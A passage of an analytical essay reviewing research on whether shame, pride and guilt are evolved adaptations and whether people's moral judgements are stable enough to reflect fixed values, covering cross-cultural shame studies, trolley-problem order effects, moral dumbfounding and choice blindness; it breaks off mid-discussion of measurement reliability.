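*Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues, 2016) tested the prediction about shame using 29 descriptions of things that might lower a person in others' eyes, such as neglecting one's children, being stingy, having poor table manners and not knowing how to load a gun. In the United States, India and Israel, some people rated how negatively they would view someone who fitted each description, and others rated how much shame they would feel if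 it were true of themselves. The researchers averaged the ratings for each description and calculated the correlation between disapproval and shame across the descriptions.

A correlation of 1 means that the two averages rise and fall together in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that neither helps to predict the other in this way. Suppose that on a four-point scale disapproval averages 3.8 for stealing, 3.0 for stinginess and 1.5 for ugliness, while shame averages 3.6, 3.1 and 1.9. The correlation is above 0.99 because shame falls almost in proportion to disapproval. Since different people gave the two kinds of rating, nobody could have produced the match by keeping their own answers consistent.

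Shame matched disapproval well in all three countries, while sadness and anxiety, which often accompany shame, did not. But people in these countries watch many of the same films and read much of the same news. *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* (Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues, 2018) therefore repeated the comparison with 899 people in 15 small communities, including Shuar foragers in Ecuador, farmers in Nepal and herders in Mongolia. *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies* (Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues, 2018) studied pride among 567 people in ten such communities. One group was asked how positively they would view someone with a good quality, such as having many skills, being generous or being able to defend oneself, and another was asked how much pride they would feel if they had that quality.

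| Emotion and place | Descriptions | Average correlation with local opinion | Average correlation with opinion elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame in three countries | 29 (24 in Israel) | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Shame in 15 small communities | 12 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Pride in 10 small communities | 10 | 0.66 | 0.29 |

The right-hand column compares, for instance, how ashamed the Shuar would be of each thing with how badly Nepali farmers think of it. The Shuar have no reason to care what Nepali farmers think, so a high number means the two communities look down on much the same things.

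The correlation between shame and local opinion was at least 0.69 in every one of the 15 communities, and it was higher than the correlation with foreign opinion in 81 per cent of comparisons. Communities that were close together, spoke similar languages or had similar religions did not agree more strongly than the rest, which suggests that they had not simply borrowed their standards from each other.

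The results for pride are less consistent. The correlation between pride and local opinion was between 0.64 and 0.92 in six communities, but only between 0.36 and 0.48 in Tuva in Siberia, the Chinese villages, and the Japanese farming and fishing communities. With ten descriptions, correlations this low could easily arise by chance. The pride of the Mayangna of Nicaragua matched Tuvan opinion much better (0.87) than the Tuvans' own pride did (0.36), but only 29 Tuvans took part, divided between the two kinds of rating, so this difference may well be noise.

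One community's opinions only weakly predict another's pride. A correlation of 0.29 means that the opinions account for about 8 per cent of the variation in pride. In 19 of 90 comparisons, the correlation was negative. Pride may work the same way everywhere, but these data only modestly support the idea that people everywhere are proud of the same things.

The researchers told Estrada (2018, *The Value of Pride*) that they would expect wide variation in how well pride matched local values if it were more like a cultural invention. The match ranged from 0.36 to 0.92, which could be called wide, but ten descriptions are too few to show how much of that variation is real. The case for pride also rests on an earlier study, *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* (Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues, 2017), which found a close match in all 16 countries it covered. Happiness,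 amusement and excitement did not follow other people's opinions the way pride did.

### What the correlations leave open

All of these participants were imagining how they would feel. Sznycer and colleagues reply that their theory is about imagined shame, because shame can guide a choice only if people anticipate it before they act. That is fair, but the studies didn't observe any choices.

The correlations also cannot show that shame has the right strength. If everyone felt half as much shame about everything, the correlations would be the same, but people would take other people's lunches much more often. Because the researchers averaged the ratings, a community's average shame could closely follow local opinion even if many individuals were ashamed of quite different things.

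Agreement between societies also depends partly on the choice of descriptions. The researchers wrote them in general terms, such as "He is lazy" instead of "he fishes only once a week", so that they would make sense anywhere. This makes agreement more likely, because two villages can both despise laziness but disagree about who is lazy. In a follow-up to the three-country study, the researchers chose some things that Indians find more shameful than Americans do, and others that Americans find more shameful. Where Indian and American opinions were uncorrelated, shame in one country no longer matched opinion in the other.

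The match with local opinion also has a simpler explanation. A person who believes that stealing is worse than bad table manners will think less of a thief than of a messy eater, and will be more ashamed to be a thief. She doesn't need to estimate what her neighbours think. If most people in her village share her standards, shame and disapproval will be highly correlated, even if everyone is thinking only about right and wrong. Someone who thinks people have terminal values could therefore have predicted most of these results.

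More studies of the same kind will not remove this difficulty, but they do show that the correlations are reliable. Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020) repeated the original shame and pride studies after publicly committing to a method and criteria for success, and both replications succeeded. Sznycer's involvement makes the replications less independent than one would like. *How pride works* looked at several responses the theory connects with pride, such as wanting to tell people about an achievement and wanting better treatment, and found that they grew stronger together in the United States and India.

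*The Shame System Operates With High Precision* used 75 descriptions of behaviour with participants in the United States and India. A third of the behaviours were appropriate, a third mildly disgraceful and a third disgraceful. Comparing behaviours within each third tests whether shame distinguishes between acts that are almost equally bad. Across all 75, American shame correlated at 0.79 with Indian disapproval. Within each third, shame in one country still tended to correlate with disapproval in the other, but often too weakly to rule out chance.

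### Shame without wrongdoing

To tell whether shame depends on other people's opinions or a person's own standards, we need cases where the two conflict. Attributional theories, a prominent group in psychology, hold that shame comes from falling short of one's own standards and blaming one's whole self for it. On this view, a student who fails an exam feels guilty if she thinks she should have worked harder, but ashamed if she thinks she is stupid. The strongest version holds that people worry about what others think because they feel ashamed, not the other way round. If Sznycer is right, people should feel shame whenever others think badly of them, even if they know they did nothing wrong.

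Robertson and colleagues asked American adults to imagine being a waiter in a bar where staff share tips. To get change, the waiter puts a $50 note in the tip box and takes out $50 in smaller notes. Some participants read that he was alone. Others read that two colleagues came in as he was taking the money out, and either were distracted by looking for a lost phone or stared straight at him. Participants expected more shame when the colleagues were more likely to think he was stealing, although the increase from distracted to staring colleagues was small enough to be due to chance.

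The researchers also ran an experiment with real groups. Fifty-seven female students got to know each other in groups of four to six, earned tokens, and then chose how many to give to a common fund. In a group of four, the experimenters turned each token given into 1.5 tokens and divided them equally, so the giver got back only 0.375. A student earned most by giving nothing, but the group earned most if everyone gave everything. The experimenters told each student that all the others had given everything. They then told a random half that everybody wanted to keep working with them, and the other half that nobody did, with comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help."

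The rejected students felt more ashamed than the accepted ones. How much a student had given made no measurable difference to shame, and rejection had about the same effect on those who had given every token. These students could hardly have thought that they had failed to help. But there were only 25 of them, 13 rejected and 12 accepted, and the difference in shame between the two groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, even on a lenient test.

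An attributional theorist could also say that a student who gave everything and was still rejected might have decided that she was unlikeable. She would then be ashamed of falling short of her own standards, though not for the reason given in the comments. This reply is less convincing for the waiter, who knows why his colleagues are staring, but it works rather well for a case that Robertson and colleagues use to introduce their theory. Police pressed a sailor to confess to a rape and murder that he could not have committed, because he was on duty aboard ship. He later apologised to the victim's family, but by then he had come to believe that he was responsible, so his shame may have come from that false belief. People who feel ashamed after a wrongful conviction while still insisting that they are innocent would be better evidence.

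These experiments give reasonable though not strong evidence that other people's contempt can cause shame without any wrongdoing. This counts against using shame as a guide to what someone judges to be wrong. The waiter is ashamed but knows he is innocent, much as the careful driver who hit a child may feel guilty while judging himself not at fault. It also counts against the premise that feelings produce moral judgements, at least for shame. But a person who wants others' respect for its own sake would also feel bad in the waiter's position, since he is about to lose that respect.

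### The evidence on guilt

No one seems to have tested guilt in anything like the way Sznycer and his colleagues tested shame in 15 communities. In his 2019 review, Sznycer said that his approach made predictions about anticipated guilt but that data to test them were missing. The evidence on guilt he does cite comes from separate experiments, most of which other psychologists designed to answer other questions.

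Some of it fits his theory well. People tend to feel guilty about those they are close to. They feel guilty about failing to help but not about being unattractive. They feel guilty even if nobody else knows what they did. Making people feel guilty increases generosity among the selfish but not among those who are already generous. We should expect this if guilt corrects for giving too little weight to other people's welfare, because someone who already gives it enough weight has nothing to correct.

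Other findings are surprising whichever theory we start from. When a third person is present, guilty people sometimes compensate their victim at the third person's expense instead of their own. This makes some sense if guilt only raises the weight they put on the victim's welfare, since the victim benefits and the guilty person loses nothing. It is harder to explain if their guilt came from valuing fairness.

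*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* and *When It's Good to Feel Bad* both use mathematical models like O'Connor's. These models represent behaviour, not feelings, which limits what they add. They can show that apologising or avoiding wrongdoing would have been advantageous under certain conditions, but experiments are needed to test whether human guilt works by changing the weight we put on particular people.

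### Heyes and the cultural alternative

Cecilia Heyes would accept that people everywhere follow norms, but in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) she rejects the view, which Kelly finds persuasive, that we inherit a psychological system devoted to norms. She thinks our genes give us general ways of learning, such as learning from reward and punishment, which many species use for many purposes. On her account, children also learn to think explicitly about rules through conversation and correction, so each generation passes on both its rules and much of the ability to understand them.

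Heyes's approach suggests an explanation for Sznycer's correlations, though she was writing about norms in general. Children in every society depend on other people and get into trouble for doing what those people dislike. If a child learns well from punishment, then the more her neighbours condemn an act, the more she will come to dread doing it. Her shame will then match local opinion, even if no part of her mind evolved to produce that match.

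Sznycer and colleagues argue against a cultural explanation on the grounds that distance, language and religion did not account for the agreement between their 15 communities. This makes it unlikely that the communities copied each other. But they could have reached similar standards independently, because any small community will have trouble with people who steal, cheat or refuse to share. The researchers consider this unlikely too, since the communities live in such different ways. Yet herders and fishermen both have reason to condemn theft, even though they make their living differently.

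Posture gives better evidence that part of pride is inborn. Tracy and Matsumoto (2008) studied photographs of judo competitors at the Olympic and Paralympic Games and found that winners blind from birth raised their arms and expanded their chests much as sighted winners did. The blind winners could not have learned this by watching anyone. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* reports that observers automatically associate such displays with high status, so the displays could well have been useful to our ancestors. But a person can inherit a way of expressing pride and still have to learn what to be proud of.

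Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught children aged five to eight, in eight societies, a rule for a sorting game and then let them watch another child play by a different rule. In all eight societies some children stepped in to correct the other player, though how often and in what way varied. Anyone who believes in an inborn norm system would expect this, but so could Heyes, because by the age of five children have heard thousands of corrections themselves. A more informative study would test whether children learn what others disapprove of faster than they learn equally useful facts about objects.

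### Whether moral judgement itself evolved

The philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon raise a different doubt in *Evolution of Morality* (2010). They distinguish three meanings of "morality evolved". The first is only that some of the psychology we use in moral life evolved, such as certain emotions, and they think this is well supported. The second is that we evolved a capacity to follow and enforce norms, for which they find the evidence promising but incomplete. The third is that selection favoured moral judgement in particular, as distinct from judgements about manners, religion or custom, and they think the case for this is weak.

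Every known society has norms, but it is less clear that every society treats some of them as distinctly moral. Westerners tend to say that hitting people would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it, while eating with the wrong fork is wrong only where people have a rule about forks. Machery and Mallon doubt that this distinction is universal. Machery later argued that morality, as a separate kind of norm, is a historical invention.

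Their argument limits what we can conclude from Sznycer's research, even if all of it is correct. The shame studies included ugliness and poor table manners as well as stealing, and the theory treats them alike because any of them can lower a person in others' eyes. We therefore learn nothing about how people judge that something is wrong from the theory's success in predicting shame at being ugly. Guilt is closer to moral judgement, but there is less evidence about it than about pride or shame.

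Many societies approve of the same kinds of cooperative conduct, and a defender of evolved moral judgement can cite this agreement as evidence. But evolved emotions, learning and common sense could explain why people agree that theft is bad, without an evolved capacity for specifically moral judgement. Sznycer thinks that appeals to norms explain very little. He complains that researchers often decide what the norm was after seeing what made people ashamed, and he points out that shame leads people to lie and hide things, which does little to promote obedience to norms.

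### Are these just stories?

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of inventing a useful purpose for every trait. Spandrels are the triangular spaces that result from resting a dome on arches. Artists decorated the ones in San Marco, in Venice, so well that a visitor might think the architect had made them for the decoration. Shame could similarly be a by-product of other abilities. People who can predict what others will think, and who dislike losing friends, might dread disgrace even if no mechanism evolved specifically for that.

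The objection has some force against Sznycer's account of shame. Shame can lead people to confess or deny, to apologise or attack, and to seek company or avoid it. He explains all of these as ways of limiting the damage to a person's standing, with the choice depending on which will work best. Because his account allows for all of these responses, it may not predict which one will occur. He admits that no one has yet fully worked out when shame leads to each response.

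But he does report experiments in which shame's effect depended on the circumstances, as he would expect. Selfish people cooperated more when made to feel ashamed in a game where they moved second, after their partner had already cooperated, so that cheating could only look selfish. Shame had no such effect when both players chose at the same time and a cheat could claim to have feared being cheated. This is harder to invent after the fact, and we wouldn't expect it if shame simply made people want to be good.

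Some of the theory's predictions were much more likely to fail than others. Most people would have guessed that stealing is more shameful than bad table manners and that others think worse of it, so confirming this gives the theory little support. The prediction that an innocent person would feel ashamed was riskier, because attributional theorists had reason to expect the opposite. Unfortunately, the studies of the safer prediction had the largest samples.

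None of the studies tested what happened in the past, so Sznycer has to argue from present design, as Symons does with the eye. The eye is a much stronger case, because we know of nothing except selection that could have shaped a lens so precisely to focus light, whereas ordinary learning could produce much of the fit between shame and local opinion.

### Evolved emotions in the service of values

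Even if Sznycer is right that pride, shame and guilt are all adaptations, his account of guilt suggests that people could also have terminal values. He argues that selection led us to value the welfare of relatives and close friends even when they cannot notice how we treat them or retaliate, as with an infant. When this concern is too weak, guilt increases it, so the other person's welfare counts for more when we later compare possible actions. Sznycer et al. deny that guilt is itself a "goal-directed mechanism", because it doesn't compare the actions and choose the best. If a mother feels guilty about neglecting her baby and then cares more about him, the guilt is an executed adaptation, but her concern for the baby could still be a terminal value.

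Pride fits the learning account just as easily. Sznycer and colleagues describe it as an internal reward that can keep people working at something demanding because others value it. Byrnes's Approval Reward has much the same effect. The two accounts differ over whether evolution supplied a mechanism that estimates what others will think, or a simpler reward from which people learn to predict it.

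The person who finds the wallet is a difficult case for Sznycer. With nobody watching, the chance of discovery is low, so he would predict little shame. He would also seem to predict little guilt, since the owner is a stranger and, according to his review, guilt follows accidental harm more than deliberate harm. Yet many people would feel guilty about deliberately keeping a stranger's money. He could answer that our ancestors seldom met complete strangers, or that the finder feels guilty because she suspects she has underestimated how much the owner needs the money.

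We can test that last answer. Her guilt should grow if she learns that the money was the owner's rent, and mostly disappear if she learns that he is a millionaire who won't miss it. Even if it did disappear, she might still think she had done wrong and post the wallet back.

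## Whether moral judgements are consistent enough to express fixed values

Someone who posts a wallet back without feeling guilty is acting on a moral judgement, and the rival accounts make different predictions about how stable such judgements are. If she has fixed values in the demanding sense, with a single objective behind all her choices, her judgement of an act depends on what she thinks the act is and what she thinks will come of it. It should stay the same if a researcher describes the act in different words, or asks about it after another case instead of before. If her judgement is an evolved response to a trigger, or a learned feeling that some situations bring out more than others, it could easily change, because the wording and the previous case may be part of what triggers it.

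Changing the means is a less decisive test of consistency, because a person can care how a result comes about. Someone who permits killing by pulling a lever but forbids killing by hand may be consistent, but she should then be willing to say that the difference between the two methods matters.

Consistent moral judgements would also be only weak evidence of fixed values, because triggered responses can be very reliable, like the goose's egg-rolling. Inconsistent judgements could be strong evidence against fixed values.

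### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, although moral philosophers should be the most consistent, since they know the standard cases and spend their careers looking for contradictions. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect, recruiting 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

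Each participant rated two versions of the tram problem on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. The other version was either Push, in which he shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which he pulls a lever that drops the victim into its path.

| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
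|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so ratings of diverting the boxcar went from mildly good to mildly bad when people had just judged one of the other cases. Ratings of pushing changed much less. It seems people who have condemned pushing feel some pressure to condemn diverting the boxcar too, but people who have approved of diverting it do not go on to approve of pushing.

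We can't tell from the averages how many people the order affected, but we can work out a minimum. When Switch came first, 24 per cent gave Switch and Push the same rating, and when Push came first, 45 per cent did. The researchers assigned the order at random, so for at least 21 people in every 100, the order determined whether they rated the two cases the same. The other 79 may have had settled views.

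Expertise did not visibly reduce the effect of order. Among the 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the corresponding figures for both pairs of cases together were 26 and 56 per cent, though this group was too small to show that they were more affected than other philosophers. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the tram problem shifted as much as the rest. Half of all the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and were made to wait 15 seconds. They took about twice as long over the tram cases, but the order affected them just as much.

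The same people also chose between two programmes for responding to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 600 people would die under the first, and there was a three in four chance that all 800 would die under the second. Someone might choose the first because they dislike gambling with lives, or the second because they can't accept 600 certain deaths, but the wording shouldn't change their choice. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32 per cent when it mentioned people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. So the wording determined the answer for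 at least 47 in every 100 philosophers.

Participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", so that the two versions were not equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have had the same effect whether a scenario came first or second. But people who had already answered one version were noticeably less swayed by the wording of the next.

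The comparison between Push and Drop tests whether people stand by judging one method of harm worse than another. Participants rated pushing the victim 0.8 points worse than dropping him with a lever. But when asked whether harming one person to help several is worse if done in a personal, face-to-face way, only about one in eight said yes, and twice as many said it was better. Even if everyone in that eighth had rated pushing at the bottom of the scale and dropping at the top, a gap of 6 points, they would have added only 0.75 points to the average difference. So some participants must have responded to a feature they did not think mattered, as we would expect if people learn an aversion to pushing in childhood.

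General principles may be more stable than verdicts on cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Sixty-two per cent accepted it when Switch came before Push, compared with 46 per cent when Push came first. This effect did not appear in the larger study, where the figures were 59 and 62 per cent. But philosophers who had read about a push were less likely than those who had read about a trapdoor to call personal harm morally better (22 per cent against 32), so the cases still had some influence on their principles.

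According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed that the order in which cases are presented affects moral philosophers' judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say their result surprised them, and they still doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would treat Push and Switch alike in one order and not the other. They may be right, since their figures are compatible with many people giving the same answers in either order. But the studies do show that training and a short pause for thought are not enough to make people consistent.

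### Judgements without reasons

Moral dumbfounding was supposed to show that people go on condemning an act after losing every reason for it. In the best-known case, a brother and sister of college age have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In 2000, Haidt and two colleagues put this and other stories to 31 students, and an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out each harm they mentioned. At first 20 per cent said what the siblings did was all right, and by the end only 32 per cent did. Many of the rest said they couldn't explain why, but just knew it was wrong.

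Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons all along. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The claim that the relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that no one would face bad consequences averaged 20.

They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of the 21 changed their minds, and 15 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's standard they were dumbfounded. But at the end, all 21 said they could not believe that nobody would be worse off. The interviewer asked 17 of them why they had dropped reasons they evidently still believed. All 17 agreed that they shouldn't have, and most said they had felt pressed to or had thought the rules of the exercise required it.

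In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral rule is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one withdrew her condemnation, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. Only the fourth, one student in 53, stuck to his verdict and could not reconcile it with his other answers.

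This figure may understate how common dumbfounding is, because the other 39 students had a reason to object and so could not be dumbfounded. Comparing the two groups is more informative. About 32 of those 39 condemned the siblings, compared with 4 of the 14 who had no reason to object. The verdicts were therefore closely related to the students' beliefs and principles, though we can't tell which came first. Royzman and colleagues accept that people who sense that an act is wrong may infer that it must have hurt somebody.

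Later work supports a milder form of the phenomenon. The course notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe an experiment in which a second mental task made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgements. Cillian McHugh and colleagues found much the same in 2023 with a far larger sample, and in another paper that year reported dumbfounded answers in China, India and the Middle East. If people given a second task offer fewer reasons but make the same judgements, then finding reasons and making judgements are at least partly separate activities.

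Moral dumbfounding, in which people can't justify a moral judgement but still hold it, does not clearly count against terminal values. Hume describes a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. We don't think he is confused. A student who says that incest is just wrong may also have reached a value she holds for its own sake. Dumbfounding would be a problem for someone who claimed to care only about harm but condemned a harmless act, and Royzman and colleagues found one such person.

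### Defending the opposite view

If people have firm moral views, they ought to notice when somebody swaps one for its opposite. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 passers-by in a park. The volunteers rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some judged general principles, and others judged issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight terrorism. When they turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip of paper came off and exposed altered statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should forbid such monitoring now appeared to have strongly agreed that the state should permit it. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain some of their answers.

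People accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of them accepted at least one. Many also argued for the position they had rejected minutes earlier. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts, and for 53 per cent of participants all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the reversed view. People accepted reversals of strong opinions too. The unnoticed reversals changed people's ratings by 4.4 points on average, and about a third of reversals went uncorrected even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more of the reversals than others did, but those who were politically active noticed more of the reversals on current issues.

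The person defending her "new" view may still hold her old view and be mistaken about what it is, or her view may have changed without her noticing. Only the second possibility is incompatible with fixed values, but if the first is right, asking people is an unreliable way to discover their values.

The experiment is equally hard to reconcile with the theory that moral judgements are gut reactions. If the thought of government surveillance triggers immediate disapproval, reading a statement in favour of it should do the same and make the reader stop. Hall and colleagues draw this conclusion too, and suggest that argument plays a larger part in moral judgement than theories based on feeling allow.

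However, people may notice the swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this by having 41 people choose the more beautiful of two photographs and then showing them the one they had rejected. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they were later asked to pick out the swapped pictures, they identified more than four-fifths of those they had let pass. Their pupils had widened at swaps they did not mention. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and most of those who had never objected thought the swaps were part of the experiment. When 23 other people chose between faces, they later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, so the result depends a good deal on the material.

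That experiment didn't involve moral judgements, and a photograph may be easier to remember than which of two opposite sentences one ticked. Hall and colleagues also gave their participants several chances to say they had noticed something, and few who had stayed silent until then did so. Still, politeness probably explains part of their result.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered some of the answers that 140 people had given about politics. Participants corrected half the changes, but their attitudes had shifted when they rated the same issues again, and remained shifted a week later. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, did the same with questions such as whether there is life after death. They found a large shift towards the false answers, and religious people were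 no less likely than atheists to notice a change. Participants who privately knew that an answer wasn't theirs could still have persuaded themselves of it by defending it. Whether or not they knew, their later attitudes would be partly a result of the deception.

### Values made when someone asks

The usual explanation for such results is that people often have no stored answer to report. When a researcher asks how bad an act is or how much something is worth, they form an answer by combining whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this constructed preference. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared it to a baseball umpire who holds that a pitch is neither a ball nor a strike until he calls it.

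The theory grew out of gambling experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971. They offered people a bet with a high chance of a small win and another with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each, named a higher price for the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that asking for a price makes people think about the size of the prize, because both are sums of money, while asking for a choice makes them think about their chances of winning. If people had a settled value for each bet, both questions should have produced the same ranking.

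Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that even an irrelevant number can affect a valuation. They asked business students whether they would buy various products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Their prices were consistent relative to each other even though the overall level was arbitrary, so an economist who saw only how the prices compared could easily conclude that the students were acting on stable preferences.

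Sometimes people have no fixed view even on whether they would pay for an experience or need to be paid for it. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same three researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. When both groups then learned that the reading was free, 35 per cent of the first group wanted to come, compared with 8 per cent of the second. In another experiment, students heard a sample of the reading first. Those asked how much they would pay to attend still offered more for a longer reading, while those asked how much they would need to be paid still demanded more for a longer one.

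People tend to stick to their first answer. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes preferences as malleable until an initial decision "imprints" them, and largely fixed afterwards. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) connects this with choice blindness, since in both cases an accidental influence on one choice can persist through later ones. The philosophers who judged Push first and then rated Switch less favourably may also have been trying to stay consistent with the answer they had just given.

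The evidence that arbitrary numbers affect the prices people set is weaker than it once looked. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) found that random numbers had little or no effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated an experiment in which people set a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original. Arbitrary numbers do seem to change prices, but by much less than a factor of three. Prices are also a poor model for moral verdicts in one respect, because hardly anyone has a reason to know what a keyboard is worth to them to the nearest $10, whereas most people have thought about whether it is all right to steal.

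A moderate version of the theory fits the evidence best. People come to a moral question with likes and aversions of their own, such as an aversion to pushing people and a wish that fewer people should die. But they have no fixed way of weighing these against each other, so they have to work that out on the spot. If this version is right, people should be consistent about which things matter to them, but their judgements of how much each one matters should vary.

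### What stays the same

In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), the psychologist Milton Rokeach had people rank 18 "terminal values", such as freedom, equality and a comfortable life, by importance, and then rank 18 "instrumental values", such as being honest or ambitious. He used "terminal" for goals in life and "instrumental" for ways of behaving, so honesty counted as instrumental even for someone who valued it for its own sake. When people ranked the terminal values again a few weeks later, their new rankings typically correlated with the first at between 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation was somewhat weaker after a year or more.

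Shalom Schwartz's later surveys, which researchers have used in more than 80 countries, measure ten broader values. He arranges them in a circle, with values that are easy to pursue together next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power, for example, is opposite universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that those who cared more than others about values such as tradition and security mostly still did at the end. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2009) found that when people come to care more about one value, they tend to care less about those that conflict with it, as with power and universalism.

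A high correlation between a person's rankings in different years is weaker evidence of stable values than it seems. In most countries, people rank kindness to those close to them at or near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings will be similar. A person's rankings are evidence of her own stability only to the extent that they match each other better than they match a stranger's. The New Zealand study avoids this problem because it compares people with each other.

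The questions are also extremely general. Two people can both put honesty first and disagree about whether keeping a wallet is dishonest, or agree that it is and differ in how much money it would take to tempt them to keep it. General answers are not necessarily firm, either. In the clipboard experiment, people corrected 44 per cent of the reversals of abstract principles and 50 per cent of the reversals on current issues, a difference that was not significant.

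Rokeach showed that a single session could change people's rankings for more than a year. He told students that others at their university ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that this meant they cared about their own freedom and not much about other people's. Students who heard this ranked equality higher than a comparison group did 15 to 17 months later, and were more likely to respond to a letter from a civil rights organisation. The inconsistency evidently bothered them because of something they cared about, but their ranking of equality was not fixed.

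### Values that people refuse to trade

Some values look too firm to have been made up on the spot. Many people say that no sum of money would justify selling a child or letting a species die out. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call such values "protected", and the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls them "sacred".

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock et al., 2000) describes an experiment in which participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or save the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought less of him if he agonised before choosing the boy than if he chose the boy at once. When he had to choose between two boys who both needed the transplant, they thought better of him for taking his time. They were judging whether he was willing to put a price on a life, as well as what happened to the boy.

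A person who would not trade a value for anything violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern continuity condition, so no ordinary utility function describes her preferences. But hardly anyone behaves this way. Someone who put a child's life above any amount of money would never drive a child to the cinema, because the trip carries a tiny risk of death and the only benefit is a film. Baron and Leshner (2000) found that people who had declared a value absolute would often give up some of it when the loss was small or unlikely enough. Tetlock found that many opponents of a market in human organs softened when he described it as the only way to save certain lives, which meant weighing lives against lives instead of against money.

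Outside the laboratory, people can hold protected values very stubbornly. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) described possible peace agreements to Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees. Among those who regarded the land or the right of return as sacred, adding money to the agreement increased both anger and willingness to support violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, with no material value, reduced both. If they had simply wanted land and money in some fixed proportion, more money could not have made the offer worse. Their responses are consistent if they wanted not to have sold the land, but only people who already understood what the land meant to them could have predicted this.

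People reliably refuse to trade protected values such as lives or land when the choice is presented as a trade, but they often make the same trade when it is described differently. This looks more like following a rule about what one may openly trade than giving lives or land infinite weight.

### Whether the inconsistency is noise

A defender of fixed values can say that all of this is just error. People get tired, misread questions and tick the wrong box, and a bathroom scale that wobbles doesn't show that nobody has a weight. We can write the idea as:

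judgement = value + error

If the errors are random, they should go in both directions and cancel out over many judgements. They should also not depend on the order or the wording, and should shrink when people take more care.

Some moral inconsistency does follow this pattern. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat in tests, steal coins and lie. Whether a child cheated on one occasion was a poor guide to whether he would on another, with a typical correlation between two tests of only about 0.2. Many psychologists concluded that there was no such thing as an honest child. But if each test reflects some real honesty and a lot of chance, adding up several tests should give a much steadier score. The standard formula for k tests that correlate at r is:

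reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

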